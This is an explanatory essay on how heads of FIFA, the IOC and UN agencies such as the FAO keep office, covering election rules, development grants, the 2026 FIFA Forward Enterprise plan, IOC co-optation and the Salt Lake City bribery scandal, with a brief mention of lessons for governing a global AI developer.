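# Self-Perpetuating Leadership in FIFA, the IOC and Other International Bodies

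## FIFA, the IOC and UN agencies: who elects the head and who can check them

Most international organisations have an executive head, such as a president, director-general or secretary-general, who runs their daily business. The members choose the head and have the formal power to replace them, but in practice the heads of several bodies have stayed for decades. João Havelange led FIFA, the world governing body of football, for 24 years. Juan Antonio Samaranch led the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which owns the Olympic Games, for 21 years. Two successive directors-general ran the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for a combined 36 years. Some long-serving heads stayed in office through scandals, and some changed rules that would have ended their time in office. How they kept their positions, and what eventually removed a few of them, matters to anyone designing a new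 international body, especially one without rivals, such as a single global developer of advanced AI.

FIFA, the IOC and the UN agencies each have an assembly of members and a smaller board that governs between the assembly's meetings. These are the Congress and the Council at FIFA, and the Session and the Executive Board at the IOC. The organizations differ mainly in who their members are.

### FIFA and Swiss association law

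FIFA is legally a Swiss association, the same form that small local clubs use. The *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) gives a group with a non-commercial purpose legal personality once its written articles show the intention to exist as a corporate body. The general meeting of members is the association's highest body. It appoints and supervises the committee and may dismiss it at any time, with a statutory right to do so for good cause. One-fifth of the members can force a meeting. A member who has not consented to an unlawful resolution has one month to challenge it in court. Large associations must also submit their accounts to outside auditors.

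However, the code provides no public supervisor for associations, unlike Swiss foundations, which answer to a state authority that must ensure their assets are used for their declared purpose. An association answers to its own members, and if they don't use their powers, hardly anyone else can step in except in criminal cases.

Sports Illustrated's *How Do FIFA Presidential Elections Work?* lists 211 national football associations as FIFA members, grouped in six continental confederations that range from South America's CONMEBOL, with ten members, to Europe's UEFA, with 55. Under the Statutes of FIFA (2024), each association has one vote in the Congress, so Montserrat's vote counts as much as Brazil's. The Congress meets every year and elects a president for a four-year term in the year after each men's World Cup. The vote is by secret ballot, but a sole candidate can win by acclamation,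 which means applause or general assent without a count.

A 37-member Council governs FIFA between Congresses. The president chairs the Council but does not pick it, because the confederations and their members fill the other 36 seats. He also chairs the Congress and sits with the six confederation presidents on the Bureau, which settles urgent matters and asks the Council to ratify its decisions afterwards.

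FIFA controls its money in the same way. The Council approves the budget before the Congress votes on it, but the Council alone sets the standards for development grants to the members, and a secretariat supervised by the president and the Council handles the awards. The Council also issues the Governance Regulations, which detail the president's powers and the checks on candidates. Football Legal's *FIFA Governance Regulations* (2026) lists the latest edition, from April 2026. The Council can change these regulations by itself, whereas an amendment to the Statutes needs the support of three-quarters of the members present at the Congress.

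FIFA's rules forbid members to take disputes to ordinary courts unless a specific exception applies. Appeals go instead to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, and must be filed within 21 days. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court can annul a CAS award, but only on narrow grounds. Football supplied 77 per cent of the cases registered at CAS in 2025, according to FIFA (2026).

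A case involving a Belgian club has since created an exception to this arrangement. FIFA fined RFC Seraing and barred it from registering new players for several periods because the club had transferred part of the economic rights in some of its players to a Maltese company. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the sanctions, and two Belgian courts then considered themselves bound by the CAS award. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-600/23* (2025). It held that, because FIFA had imposed arbitration unilaterally, national courts in the EU must be able to review CAS awards in depth for consistency with EU public policy, and must disregard any national or sporting rule that prevents them from doing so. The ruling protects athletes, clubs and others with an economic activity in the EU, but it offers no obvious help to a national association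 that wants to contest a presidential election, especially if the association is outside Europe.

### The IOC, whose members are individuals

The IOC (2026) describes itself as a private, not-for-profit association under Swiss law, so the same code applies, but its members are individuals. The IOC's *Olympic Charter* (2024) caps their number at 115. Up to 70 hold their seats independently of any other office, and the rest comprise up to 15 active athletes, up to 15 leaders of international sports federations and up to 15 leaders of National Olympic Committees. Members represent the IOC in their countries rather than their countries at the IOC, and they may not take instructions that would interfere with their vote from governments or other organisations.

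The national committees have no vote at the Session and are not invited to it. The Finnish Olympic Committee's *IOC Session sets the course for the future of the Olympic Movement* quotes its executive director, Riku Tapio, on the committee's "good dialogue" with the IOC without voting rights.

The IOC Session elects the president, the vice-presidents and the rest of the Executive Board. It also elects new IOC members, but only the Board can propose candidates, a method known as co-optation. Members serve eight years and can stand again. At the Session held around the 2026 Winter Games, they re-elected 11 fellow members, according to *IOC Session re-elects a Vice-President, and elects three Executive Board members*, published by ANOC, the umbrella association of national Olympic committees. Many of the voters a president faces when seeking re-election were therefore proposed by a Board on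 which he or she sat.

The Session's financial powers cover the annual report, the financial statements and the choice of auditor. The Charter does not list a budget among them, and the Executive Board manages the finances, so the members judge spending mostly after it has happened.

Disputes go to CAS or stay with the Executive Board. *Defining the olympic legal framework and the IOC's lawmaking capability* (James and Osborn, 2025) notes that early legal analyses treated the Charter as largely immune to conventional challenge, with courts often hesitant to interfere. That leaves supervision to the members, as Swiss law intends. This arrangement suits FIFA better than the IOC, because national football associations don't depend on the FIFA president's approval to exist, while IOC members owe their seats to the IOC itself.

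### UN agencies: member states and legal immunity

States create the UN's specialised agencies by treaty, and each agency has its own constitution, budget and governing bodies. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is broadly typical. Its more than 190 member states meet every two years in a Conference, which elects the director-general by secret ballot, with one vote per state. A Council of 49 states governs between Conferences. The Conference appoints a separate chair for the Council, and the director-general attends without a vote, so the FAO's head, unlike FIFA's president, does not chair the governing council. Other agencies use different procedures. At the World Health Organization, an Executive Board narrows the field of candidates before the assembly of states appoints the head.

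The director-general drafts the FAO's budget, and the Conference sets its level by a two-thirds majority. Governments fund it according to a scale based on national income. The United States' assessed share has for many years been 22 per cent, but it has one vote, the same as the smallest contributor. Large contributors can also exert pressure by paying late or not at all.

National courts have no ordinary jurisdiction over the UN's specialized agencies. States that accept the 1947 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies grant an agency immunity from every form of legal process unless the agency waives it. Its officials have immunity for their official acts, and its executive head has the privileges of a diplomat. Employees can take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal, which for the FAO is the International Labour Organization's, but a member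 state that thinks an election was unfair has to persuade other member states. The immunity is meant to keep a host government from bullying the agency through its courts, which is a sound purpose, but it also shields the head from the kind of outside inquiry that a company director would face.

### Why members supervise so little

All three designs leave the members in charge, but the members have often done little with their authority. Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may have different aims. Having many principals, as these organizations do, makes the problem worse.

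Suppose an inquiry into wasteful spending would save N equal members a total of B, at a cost of c to the member that pushes it through. Each member gains B/N. The members as a group benefit whenever B exceeds c, but a member acting alone has a reason to act only when B/N exceeds c. In a body with FIFA's 211 members, a saving of $10 million is worth about $47,000 to each, while the member that started the inquiry bears the whole cost and most of the ill will. By contrast, a state that pays 22 per cent of an agency's budget recovers 22 per cent of any saving, which helps to explain why large contributors do much of the complaining at UN agencies.

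FIFA's president goes into a Congress better informed than the members. The secretary general, whom the Council appoints on the president's proposal, draws up the agenda from proposals by the Council and the members. Members need not receive the financial statements until a month before the Congress. FIFA's (2026) timetable for the Congress of 30 April 2026 allotted 25 minutes to the president's address and half an hour to the annual report. That half-hour is less than nine seconds per member. These times were only indicative, and members can ask questions on other occasions, but they could not audit a global business in such a meeting.

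Delegates are also agents. The president of a national association acts for clubs and players at home, who do not attend the Congress and may never learn how he voted. Supervising the head takes time, and where the head can reward loyal members and pass over awkward ones, a member who does it also risks being passed over. Selectorate theory starts from this use of rewards and models how leaders keep office by rewarding the smallest group whose support they need.

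Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, had described much of this in *Political Parties* (1911). He studied socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democrats, because they professed equality and so should have been the least likely to produce a ruling clique. He found that they produced one too. A mass membership cannot run an organisation by meeting, so it appoints officials. The officials acquire skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the funds and the party newspapers. Most members stay away from meetings and feel grateful to those who do the work. The officials come to depend on their posts for income and standing, so they defend them. Michels concluded that organisation itself leads to rule by a few, and he called this the "iron law of oligarchy".

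*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union in which two internal parties competed for office and members regularly voted incumbents out. The book attributes this to conditions that most unions lacked. Printers had strong local branches, and clubs and friendships outside the leadership's control. Union officers earned little more than working printers, so losing an election was bearable. One union is a slim basis for a general theory, but it is enough to show that Michels's law is a tendency that circumstances can strengthen or weaken. FIFA's members have some of the printers' independent organisation through their confederations, which choose their own presidents and run their own competitions, while the IOC's individual members have less.

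### Telling entrenchment from popularity

Entrenchment means using the powers of office to make losing that office less likely. Long service alone does not establish it, since members may keep a head who does the job well. A president is entrenched if the members would not re-elect him if he had no grants to distribute, no committee seats to fill and no influence over the election rules.

Nobody can run that experiment, and incumbents describe their support as freely given. In the summer of 2026, several confederations turned against Gianni Infantino, FIFA's president since 2016, over his plan to sell stakes in the World Cup to private investors. FIFA (2026) replied on 8 August that the member associations had elected him democratically and that he "continues to serve with their mandate". This was legally correct, but the same could be said of an entrenched president.

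An outside observer has to rely on signs, of which tenure is the simplest to measure.

| Leader | Body | In office as head | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| João Havelange | FIFA | 1974–1998 | 24 |
| Sepp Blatter | FIFA | 1998–2015 | 17 |
| Gianni Infantino | FIFA | 2016– | 10 so far |
| Juan Antonio Samaranch | IOC | 1980–2001 | 21 |
| Thomas Bach | IOC | 2013–2025 | 12 |
| Lamine Diack | International Association of Athletics Federations | 1999–2015 | 16 |
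| Tamás Aján | International Weightlifting Federation | 2000–2020 | 20 |
| Edouard Saouma | FAO | 1976–1993 | 18 |
| Jacques Diouf | FAO | 1994–2011 | 18 |

These are notable cases, not a random sample, so they cannot show how common long tenure is. Long tenure also does not show whether a head is popular or entrenched. Defeats of incumbents are more informative because they show that members can vote a head out. This has happened once at FIFA, in 1974, when Havelange beat the sitting president, Stanley Rous.

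Rule changes during a leader's time in office are another sign if they affect who holds power. In July 2024 the IOC Session doubled, from five to ten, the number of members who may stay on past the age limit of 70. The IOC's *Allowing more flexibility for opening ceremony venues among approved changes* (2024) gives the aim as continuity in leadership and governance. The Charter amendments reported in Reuters' *IOC accepts charter change on sports neutrality and sports programme* (2026) do not affect tenure. Some changes are hard to classify, such as the major restructuring of standing committees that FIFA's Congress approved in 2024. The Statutes now list 35 of these committees. FIFA (2026) presents the restructuring as a way to involve the member associations more closely, and it may well do so. But the Council appoints the committees' members and can dismiss them at any time, so the reform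 also created seats that a leadership can use to reward supporters.

Uncontested elections are the most ambiguous evidence. Rivals may stay out because the incumbent is clearly popular, or because they expect to lose and suffer for having run. Infantino stood unopposed in 2019 and 2023. The vote in Rabat on 18 March 2027 may be contested. Gallagher (2026), in *FIFA receives three presidential bids as Infantino faces challengers*, reports bids from Philippe Diallo, president of the French federation, and Kohzo Tashima, honorary president of the Japanese federation. FIFA's electoral committee has yet to decide which candidates to admit, and members must be told the names by 18 February.

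## How control of money wins the votes of member federations

The winner of the Rabat election will run an organisation that expects to earn $14 billion between 2027 and 2030, a record budget according to FIFA (2026). Broadcasters, sponsors and ticket buyers pay this money to FIFA, mostly for the men's World Cup. The leadership then proposes how much should go to the 211 member associations and on what terms. The grants supplement rich associations' own income, but Reuters (2026) notes that poor associations rely on them to operate.

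Because all member associations have equal votes, a president who wanted support would get the most for his money among the smallest and poorest. An extra million dollars matters little to the English association, but it can make a large difference to an association with only a handful of staff. The president wouldn't have to threaten anyone or ask for anything in return, as long as the recipients suspected that another president might be less generous.

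### Selectorate theory and how well it fits FIFA

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which rests on two quantities. The selectorate, S, is the number of people who have a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of them whose support keeps the leader in power.

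A leader can spend revenue on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, which go only to the coalition. Giving each of the coalition's W members private goods worth g costs the leader W × g. A dictator who depends on a few hundred officers can therefore make them all rich, but a prime minister who needs millions of votes can't, and does better to spend on roads and schools.

A coalition member's loyalty depends on the ratio of the coalition's size (W) to the selectorate's size (S). A challenger can promise rewards to a member who defects, but once in office he needs only W supporters and can choose them from the whole selectorate. In a simple version of the model, the defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is W/S. A loyal member receives benefits worth g in each later period, while a defector receives (W/S) × g on average and so gives up (1 − W/S) × g. With a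 coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of a million, that is 99.9 per cent of the benefits. Few people would take the risk, so the leader can keep the coalition loyal at little cost and spend the rest of the revenue as he likes.

At FIFA, S is 211 and W is 106, a bare majority if every association votes and two candidates remain. The threshold can be higher. In 2015, a first-ballot win required two-thirds of the votes, according to The Roar's *Why Blatter will win FIFA election again* (2015). With a bare majority, the ratio of W to S is about one half, so a defector gives up only half of the benefits. The ratio is roughly the same in any body that elects its leader by simple majority, including bodies that change leaders often, so it cannot by itself explain why FIFA presidents last so long.

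The theory fits better when the coalition is measured by its absolute size. Revenue of $14 billion over four years comes to $132 million for each of the 106 associations needed to win. FIFA has to spend much of its revenue on tournaments and staff, but even a small fraction of $132 million is far more than an elected government could offer each voter it needs.

The model fits FIFA poorly in other respects. Its private goods go only to supporters, but FIFA pays its main development grants to all members, and the secret ballot hides who voted against the president. If members fear punishment, it must be the loss of benefits that the leadership can give selectively, such as committee seats or the right to host a tournament. The delegates who cast the votes may also care about their own positions as much as their association's budget. Action News Jax lists stipends of $250,000 and luxury among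 the rewards that FIFA's president can hand out.

Confederation leaders also influence how the associations vote. Africa has 54 votes, Asia 46 and Oceania 11, for a total of 111, which is a majority. If the leaders of these three confederations could deliver all their members' votes, a president would need the support of only three people. In practice they can't deliver every vote. When the Asian confederation turned against Infantino in the summer of 2026, Reuters reported that Qatar, Kuwait, Lebanon, Sri Lanka and Indonesia still declared their loyalty to him.

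### From Havelange's campaign to FIFA Forward

João Havelange, a Brazilian businessman, was the first to build a FIFA presidency on these votes. By 1974 decolonisation had brought many African and Asian associations into FIFA, but Africa had only one team at that year's World Cup. Stanley Rous, the English incumbent, had also alienated African members by defending the football association of apartheid South Africa. Havelange toured the newer members and promised them a larger World Cup, a youth tournament and technical help. He beat Rous by 68 votes to 52.

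Havelange kept his main promises. The World Cup grew from 16 teams to 24 in 1982 and 32 in 1998, when Africa had five places. The Conversation's *FIFA, Blatter and Africa* describes the result as a system of patron-client relations that he created and his successor expanded. The places also benefited African football, and a fair-minded president might have granted them without any thought of votes.

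Havelange paid for his promises with money from sponsorship and television. Horst Dassler, whose family owned the sportswear company Adidas, helped bring in sponsors and later founded International Sport and Leisure (ISL), a marketing company that bought World Cup rights from FIFA and resold them. ISL, which collapsed in 2001, also paid kickbacks to football officials. According to Swiss court documents released in 2012, the recipients included Havelange and Ricardo Teixeira, the long-time head of the Brazilian federation.

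The kickbacks differed from the benefits given to the electorate because they went to people with influence over the sale of rights. The two are connected in that a few officials sold the rights on everyone's behalf, and the members saw little of the process. FairSquare (2024), a human rights group, treats the ISL scandal and the later use of development money as parts of one unsustainable model of governance.

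Sepp Blatter, Havelange's chief aide, succeeded him in 1998, beating the UEFA president Lennart Johansson by 111 votes to 80. According to The Roar, opponents accused Blatter's associates of buying votes even before the ballot. The next year Blatter created the GOAL programme, which paid for pitches, training centres and association headquarters.

*The FIFA that Blatter built*, a Reuters analysis of GOAL spending from 1999, found that the smallest members received by far the most per head. Montserrat got $1.45 million, or $278 for each of its 5,215 residents, and the Cook Islands got $234 per resident. Guam and Myanmar received about $2.5 million each, which was $16 a head in Guam and less than five cents in Myanmar. India and China received a fraction of a cent per person, while Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain got nothing. FIFA's website lacked data for some projects, but those gaps could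 hardly explain differences this large.

In addition to GOAL funding, FIFA paid associations directly. Transparency International's *Football Associations* reports that each received at least $2.05 million between 2011 and 2014. Of this, $1.05 million was a one-off payment in 2014, the year before Blatter stood for a fifth term. He won in May 2015, two days after police arrested several FIFA officials in Zurich, and announced his resignation within a week.

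After his election in 2016, Gianni Infantino replaced these arrangements with the FIFA Forward programme. According to FIFA, he told member associations in 2026 that each had received $1 million over four years a decade earlier and now received about $8 million, with a further 20 per cent to come. The growth is large, but the $1 million figure matches only the regular grants and leaves out the 2014 bonus. With the bonus, each association had received about twice that amount under Blatter.

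FIFA (2026) announced in March that funding for its Forward programme would reach $2.7 billion for 2027–2030. Dividing this among the 211 member associations gives about $12.8 million each, but that is too high because confederations and regional associations also draw on the programme. Infantino's figures ($8 million plus 20 per cent) give $9.6 million per association, close to the $10 million that news reports usually cite. At $10 million each, the associations would receive $2.11 billion and the other bodies nearly $600 million.

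### The FIFA Forward Enterprise plan

On 28 July 2026, nine days after the World Cup final, FIFA (2026) announced a plan to pay its member associations much more. A new subsidiary, FIFA Forward Enterprise (FFE), would take over running tournaments and selling broadcasting rights, sponsorship, tickets and licences. Outside investors would buy a minority stake for up to $4.2 billion, at a valuation of $20 billion. FIFA would keep a majority on the subsidiary's board and sole authority over competitions, the match calendar and the rules of football.

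Press reports put the stake at about 20 per cent. It would be 21 per cent if the $20 billion included the new money, and roughly 17 per cent if it did not. Thrive Eternal, a holding company that can keep its investments indefinitely, was to be the lead investor. Joshua Kushner, whose brother Jared is Donald Trump's son-in-law, launched the company. Greg Maffei, who ran Liberty Media when it bought Formula One, advised on the plan, and FIFA engaged the bank J.P. Morgan.

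Each association's Forward grant for 2027–2030 would rise to $20 million, then to $22 million and $24 million in the next two four-year periods. FIFA's announcement compared the $20 million with a budgeted $8 million, but Dunbar (2026) reports in *Infantino abandoned his World Cup equity plan after seismic FIFA backlash* that $10 million was already due, so the increase was smaller than it looked. Each association could also take a one-off payment of up to $20 million for projects such as stadiums and training centres, which together with the 2027–2030 grant made up to $40 million.

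If all 211 associations had taken the one-off payment, it would have cost $4.22 billion, slightly more than the most FIFA hoped to raise. Almost all the investors' money would therefore have gone to the associations that vote in FIFA's elections, leaving little or nothing to develop the subsidiary. In exchange, FIFA would have permanently given up about a fifth of the subsidiary's value.

The associations had only until 19 September to decide. Infantino told them in a letter, quoted in SuperSport's *FIFA issues deadline to members over plan to sell 4 billion stake*, that the existing $2.7 billion programme would remain if they did not wish to proceed, and that the package would become available if they did, on 1 January 2027. That date was 11 weeks before the presidential election. Opponents of the plan called it "pure bribery".

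FIFA said its purpose was to spread football's wealth. Infantino argued that too little of the game's commercial value reached the places that most needed it, and that capturing more of it required a specialised business. FIFA pointed to Cabo Verde and Curaçao, which had just played in their first World Cup, as evidence of what development money could achieve.

Accounts differed on whether the money depended on an association's support. FIFA (2026) said on 31 July that every association would get the larger Forward grant whatever its position, and that the one-off payment was voluntary. A few days later, after the plan had collapsed, Reuters described a payment of $20 million to $40 million for each body that backed it. Even if FIFA's account is correct, the subsidiary could go ahead only with majority support, so the associations would have decided together whether each should have access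 to $40 million shortly before an election in which the man making the offer was a candidate.

Infantino may also have had a personal interest. FIFA's rules allow him only one more term, until 2031, and Dunbar suggests that the subsidiary could have given him a well-paid job as commissioner after that. This is a journalist's inference, and FIFA's published plan contains no such post.

The plan lasted less than four days. UEFA's members agreed unanimously to boycott all FIFA competitions, including the World Cup, until Infantino dropped it, and the Asian and North American confederations also opposed it. Carlos Cordeiro, one of Infantino's senior advisers, resigned. *UEFA 'rebuilding trust' after FIFA scraps World Cup plans* (Sexton and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Kevin Lamour, FIFA's chief operating officer, said staff had been "deceived" and called the plan "the project of one person".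 Infantino withdrew the plan late on 31 July, saying in a statement published by FIFA (2026) that the project had caused divisions which, "regardless of the level of support", no longer served its objective.

That phrase leaves open the possibility that most associations would have accepted. African associations had been broadly neutral, and the South American confederation was still studying the offer. Europe's 55 votes could not have blocked a majority. UEFA's strength lay in its teams, which held the men's, women's and club world titles. Without them, FIFA would have had much less to sell. A president who wins votes with World Cup revenue still depends on the associations whose teams generate most of it, even if those associations are a minority at the Congress.

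### The bidding after the withdrawal

Infantino's opponents then made their own offer. In a September letter, the UEFA president, Aleksander Ceferin, and his North American counterpart, Victor Montagliani, proposed that FIFA give each association an extra $10 million from its reserves, which they expected to reach $6 billion. Dunbar (2026), in *Infantino's opponents at FIFA call for $10M payments to federations*, read the letter as reassurance that the money would keep coming without Infantino.

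In October Infantino went further, proposing $6.35 billion for development in 2027–2030, including $25 million for each association (Muyita, 2026, *FIFA to offer $25M to each Member Association in new cycle*). More than $3.5 billion would come from reserves (Gallagher, 2026, *FIFA Council meets as Infantino faces funding and governance scrutiny*). Infantino also apologised for failures of communication and consultation over FFE, and the Council set up a working group on governance, but neither step satisfied the English and German associations (Gallagher, 2026, *Infantino apology fails to quell FIFA leadership challenge*).

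| Proposal (2026) | Amount per association, 2027–2030 | Main source of the extra money |
|---|---|---|
| Forward plan, March | About $10 million | Ordinary revenue |
| FIFA Forward Enterprise, July | $20 million, plus an optional $20 million | Higher commercial income and the sale of a stake |
| Ceferin and Montagliani, September | $10 million on top of existing commitments | Reserves |
| New development plan, October | $25 million | Reserves |

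The October plan undermines part of the case for FFE. Infantino had said that private investment would pay for more than FIFA could responsibly afford on its own. Within three months he proposed grants from FIFA's own funds that were more than the $20 million in regular grants under FFE, though less than the full $40 million. The Council is due to settle the details in December. The plan then needs approval from the March Congress, which will also elect the president.

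### Redistribution or vote-buying

Joseph Weiler, a law professor who sat on FIFA's governance committee, calls the system "legal bribery", Action News Jax reports. Washington Monthly's *One palm tree one vote* (2015) compares the smallest associations to rotten boroughs, the nearly empty British parliamentary constituencies that patrons controlled before 1832. Simon Chadwick, an academic who studies the business of sport, argues in New Lines Magazine's *The politics behind Africa's support for Gianni Infantino* that FIFA gives African associations "just enough" to keep them content, without helping them become independent.

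Defenders of the system make the serious argument that football's money collects in a few European leagues, which buy players from everywhere else, and that somebody has to send part of it back. Blatter called GOAL a solidarity programme that made a modest contribution to reducing inequality. Equal votes protect this redistribution, because rich associations could keep the money if votes were proportional to revenue. There is also nothing wrong with a politician winning support by doing what voters want. An African association that votes for the candidate who will build it a training centre is behaving much as voters do in any democracy.

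The pattern of spending only partly helps decide between these views. Grants meant to relieve need would take account of population and existing facilities. GOAL did badly on that test because its payments were roughly equal, even though Myanmar needed more pitches than Guam. But some of the richest associations got nothing, which counts in its favour. Equal payments suit a president looking for votes, but equal members of an association might also expect them as their share of a common surplus.

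The timing of payments also doesn't show whether they are meant to buy votes. The payments of 2014 and those planned for early 2027 both fall shortly before an election, but FIFA elects its president in the year after a World Cup, when it has the most money to hand out. Honest payments would therefore be made at the same time.

Evidence that FIFA rewarded or punished particular associations for their choices would be more convincing. Prince Ali bin Hussein, the president of Jordan's association and twice a candidate for the FIFA presidency, alleged in August 2026 that FIFA had offered to help solve problems in return for an endorsement, which he called blackmail. This is one man's accusation, and he has long opposed FIFA's leadership.

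Statistical research has not settled whether control of money wins votes. Richau et al. analyse FIFA as a political machine that trades benefits for votes, but they rely on anecdotal evidence because there have been too few cases for more sophisticated methods. The secret ballot also prevents anyone from matching an association's grants to its vote.

Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker got around a similar problem at the United Nations in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) by comparing aid to the same countries on and off the Council, whose ten elected seats change hands regularly. They found that American aid rose by 59 per cent while a country held a seat. This method is hard to apply to FIFA because an association's voting power hardly ever changes. A researcher might instead study whether associations that publicly endorsed the winner receive a disproportionate share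 of discretionary benefits, such as committee seats.

This evidence doesn't establish that the grants are bribes, since associations that oppose the president receive them too, but it is easier to show that they help the incumbent. Infantino said in October that FIFA's money belongs to the 211 associations, and also noted that their grants had grown from $1 million to $25 million each since he became president. If the money is already theirs, he deserves credit for increasing FIFA's revenue, but none for handing it over. In an election, it is hard to separate credit for raising the money from credit for distributing it. The president also has the advantage of being able to deliver grants, which a challenger from outside the leadership can only promise.

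### What formula-based grants would change

A common proposal is to distribute development money by formula instead of at officials' discretion. The Congress might, for example, reserve a fixed share of FIFA's revenue for development and divide it according to population, income and the state of local facilities. An association that met published conditions would get its money whoever was president. Officials could no longer delay a grant to an uncooperative member or speed one up for an ally, and small associations would have less to fear from a change of leadership.

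FIFA already goes part of the way towards a formula, since its headline grants are the same for every association. But equal grants still leave room for politics, as in 2026, when the two sides competed over the size of the payment without needing to favour any association. A formula would have to fix the total as well as the shares, and be hard to amend just before an election. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in legislators' pay takes effect only after the next House election. If FIFA had a similar rule for grants, incumbents and challengers could both promise an increase, but neither could pay it out before the vote.

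World Soccer Talk's *FIFA is all about ‘cash for votes’* (2015) goes further and proposes taking the money away from FIFA's leadership altogether. World Cup revenue would go into a global fund run by organisations such as the Red Cross and the United Nations, and associations would bid for grants. The fund's managers would still have discretion, but they would not depend on the bidders' votes. However, competitive bidding favours associations with the staff to write good applications, which are seldom the poorest.

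Neither scheme would ensure that the money was well spent. According to Transparency International, reporters found half-built facilities and little-used pitches in Nepal and Pakistan after FIFA had given each association about $500,000 for them. A formula also would not cover benefits that FIFA cannot divide equally. Alejandro Domínguez, who heads the South American confederation, wants Infantino to expand the 2030 World Cup to 64 teams, which would bring more matches to Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay. A president with influence over how many teams play and where can still do favours for the people who elect him.

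## How the IOC chose its own members, and what the 1999 reforms changed

The IOC funds national Olympic committees much as FIFA funds football associations, but the committees have no vote in IOC elections, so grants can't win those elections as directly. The president's influence over who is recruited as a new member matters more.

### From candidate to member

A candidate for IOC membership needs three sponsors among the existing members. According to the IOC, the chair of its Members Election Commission first assesses all the candidates, in consultation with the president, and draws up a shortlist. The commission examines the shortlisted candidates, consults the Ethics Commission about their integrity and sends its proposals to the Executive Board. The board decides which names go to the Session, where members vote by secret ballot and a candidate needs a majority of the votes cast.

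The president has a more direct role in filling the seats for leaders of federations and national Olympic committees, proposing candidates after consulting the umbrella bodies concerned. The commission checks that these candidates are eligible. The president can also propose three athletes, in addition to those elected by other athletes. Unless the Charter or the board's regulations provide otherwise, the president appoints all members of IOC commissions, so the people vetting the candidates may have been appointed by the president who proposed them.

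The Session can refuse a candidate, but it has often behaved like a club. In December 1999 Juan Antonio Samaranch, then president, proposed Lamine Diack, the new acting head of world athletics, for membership. He told the members it was of the highest importance that the holder of that post "be one of us", according to World Athletics' *Lamine Diack elected as IOC member* (1999). Only a member can become president, according to the IOC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, so co-optation also limits who can challenge or succeed the incumbent.

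### How fast a president's recruits become the majority

If the IOC replaces a randomly chosen share r of its members each year, a share (1 − r)^T of the members who elected the president remains after T years. The other members, a share 1 − (1 − r)^T of the total, joined during the presidency.

If r is 6 per cent, or about seven members a year in a body of 115, the recruits make up 39 per cent of the electorate after eight years. They become a majority in the twelfth year, at 52 per cent, and reach 73 per cent after 21 years, the length of Samaranch's presidency. The president doesn't have to do anything improper for this to happen, because members who retire or die have to be replaced.

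An age limit removes mostly older members, so departures are not random in practice. If the longest-serving members always left first, the recruits' share would be r × T, which is 72 per cent after 12 years and everybody after 17. The real figure should fall between this estimate and the one that assumes random departures, since some recent recruits also leave early, such as federation presidents who lose the post that gave them their seat.

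Recruitment under Thomas Bach, president from 2013 to 2025, suggests that 6 per cent a year is too low for his presidency. The IOC elected eight new members in 2017, and ANOC's *IOC Session in Paris elects two new Vice-Presidents and eight IOC Members* records another eight in 2024. Eight is about 7.5 per cent of a body of 107. At that rate, the random version of the model predicts that 61 per cent of members would have joined during his 12 years. This is consistent with The Inquisitor's *Jacques Rogge's late victory*, which describes a membership that Bach had "largely hand-picked himself".

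The lists of re-elected members allow a rough check against real members. Of the 11 members whom the Session re-elected in February 2026, nine had first joined in 2018, under Bach. Of the 16 re-elected in 2017, 11 had joined under Samaranch, one before him and four after. Neither group is representative of the whole membership, because members who joined in the same year come up for re-election together. But the 2017 list does show that recruits can still be members 16 years after the president who brought them in has left office.

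Members were also not necessarily loyal to the president they joined under, and the model can't measure loyalty. The best evidence about their loyalty comes from the worst crisis of Samaranch's presidency.

### The Salt Lake City scandal

Samaranch, a Spanish sports official and diplomat, became IOC president in 1980, when the organisation had little money. During the 1980s it grew rich from television rights and sponsorship, and cities began to compete hard for the Games. The members chose the host city by secret ballot, so each vote became very valuable to the bidders. François Carrard, the IOC's director-general, later told the US Congress that the organisation hadn't noticed it was going through a "growth crisis".

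On 24 November 1998 a television station in Salt Lake City reported that the organisers of the city's 2002 Winter Games had been paying for Sonia Essomba to attend university in Washington. Her late father had been the IOC member in Cameroon. The fullest account of what followed is *The Olympic Bribery Scandal*, by the historian Bill Mallon. The city's bid and organising committees had spent almost $400,000 on scholarships and similar help for 13 people, at least six of them close relatives of IOC members.

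After losing the 1998 Games to Nagano, Salt Lake City decided to court the voters. Its new plan called for "long-term, vote influencing relationships with IOC members". The organisers' own ethics board found that they had paid $111,389 to the son of David Sibandze, the member in Swaziland, and had covered the cost of a job for the son of Kim Un-yong, the member in South Korea. Jean-Claude Ganga of the Republic of the Congo benefited most. He received $70,010 in unexplained payments and made $60,000 on a land deal that an organiser had helped arrange. The bid committee also spent more than $115,000 on travel for him and his family, and his mother-in-law received a knee replacement. One consultant asked for money for "Zema Gadir", supposedly the daughter of the Sudanese member Zein El-Abdin Mohamed Ahmed Abdel Gadir. Gadir had no daughter, and "Zema" matched his own initials.

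Other bidders had behaved similarly. Nagano spent an average of $22,000 on each of 62 visiting members and later destroyed its records. Atlanta, which hosted the 1996 Games, kept files on members' tastes and weaknesses. Toronto, which had lost to Atlanta, told the IOC in 1991 that 26 members had broken the rules on visits and that at least 18 had profited from their trips. The IOC replied that Toronto had not identified any of them. Nobody outside the membership was responsible for policing members. Mallon accepts that the IOC could not force bid committees to disclose their financial records, but thinks it could have policed its own members.

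The IOC acted quickly once the story was public. Four members resigned, and in March 1999 the Session expelled six more, including Ganga. Others, including Kim, were only warned. Samaranch had received expensive guns from Salt Lake City, which he said he had passed on to the Olympic Museum. He refused to resign, and members at the same Session gave him a vote of confidence by 86 to 2, as Alex Gilady, an Israeli member, recalled in The Independent.

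With 6 per cent turnover, roughly two-thirds of those voters would have joined under Samaranch. The majority was much larger than that, so members who had joined before his presidency evidently supported him too, perhaps because he had rescued the IOC's finances, or because few of them wanted a longer inquiry.

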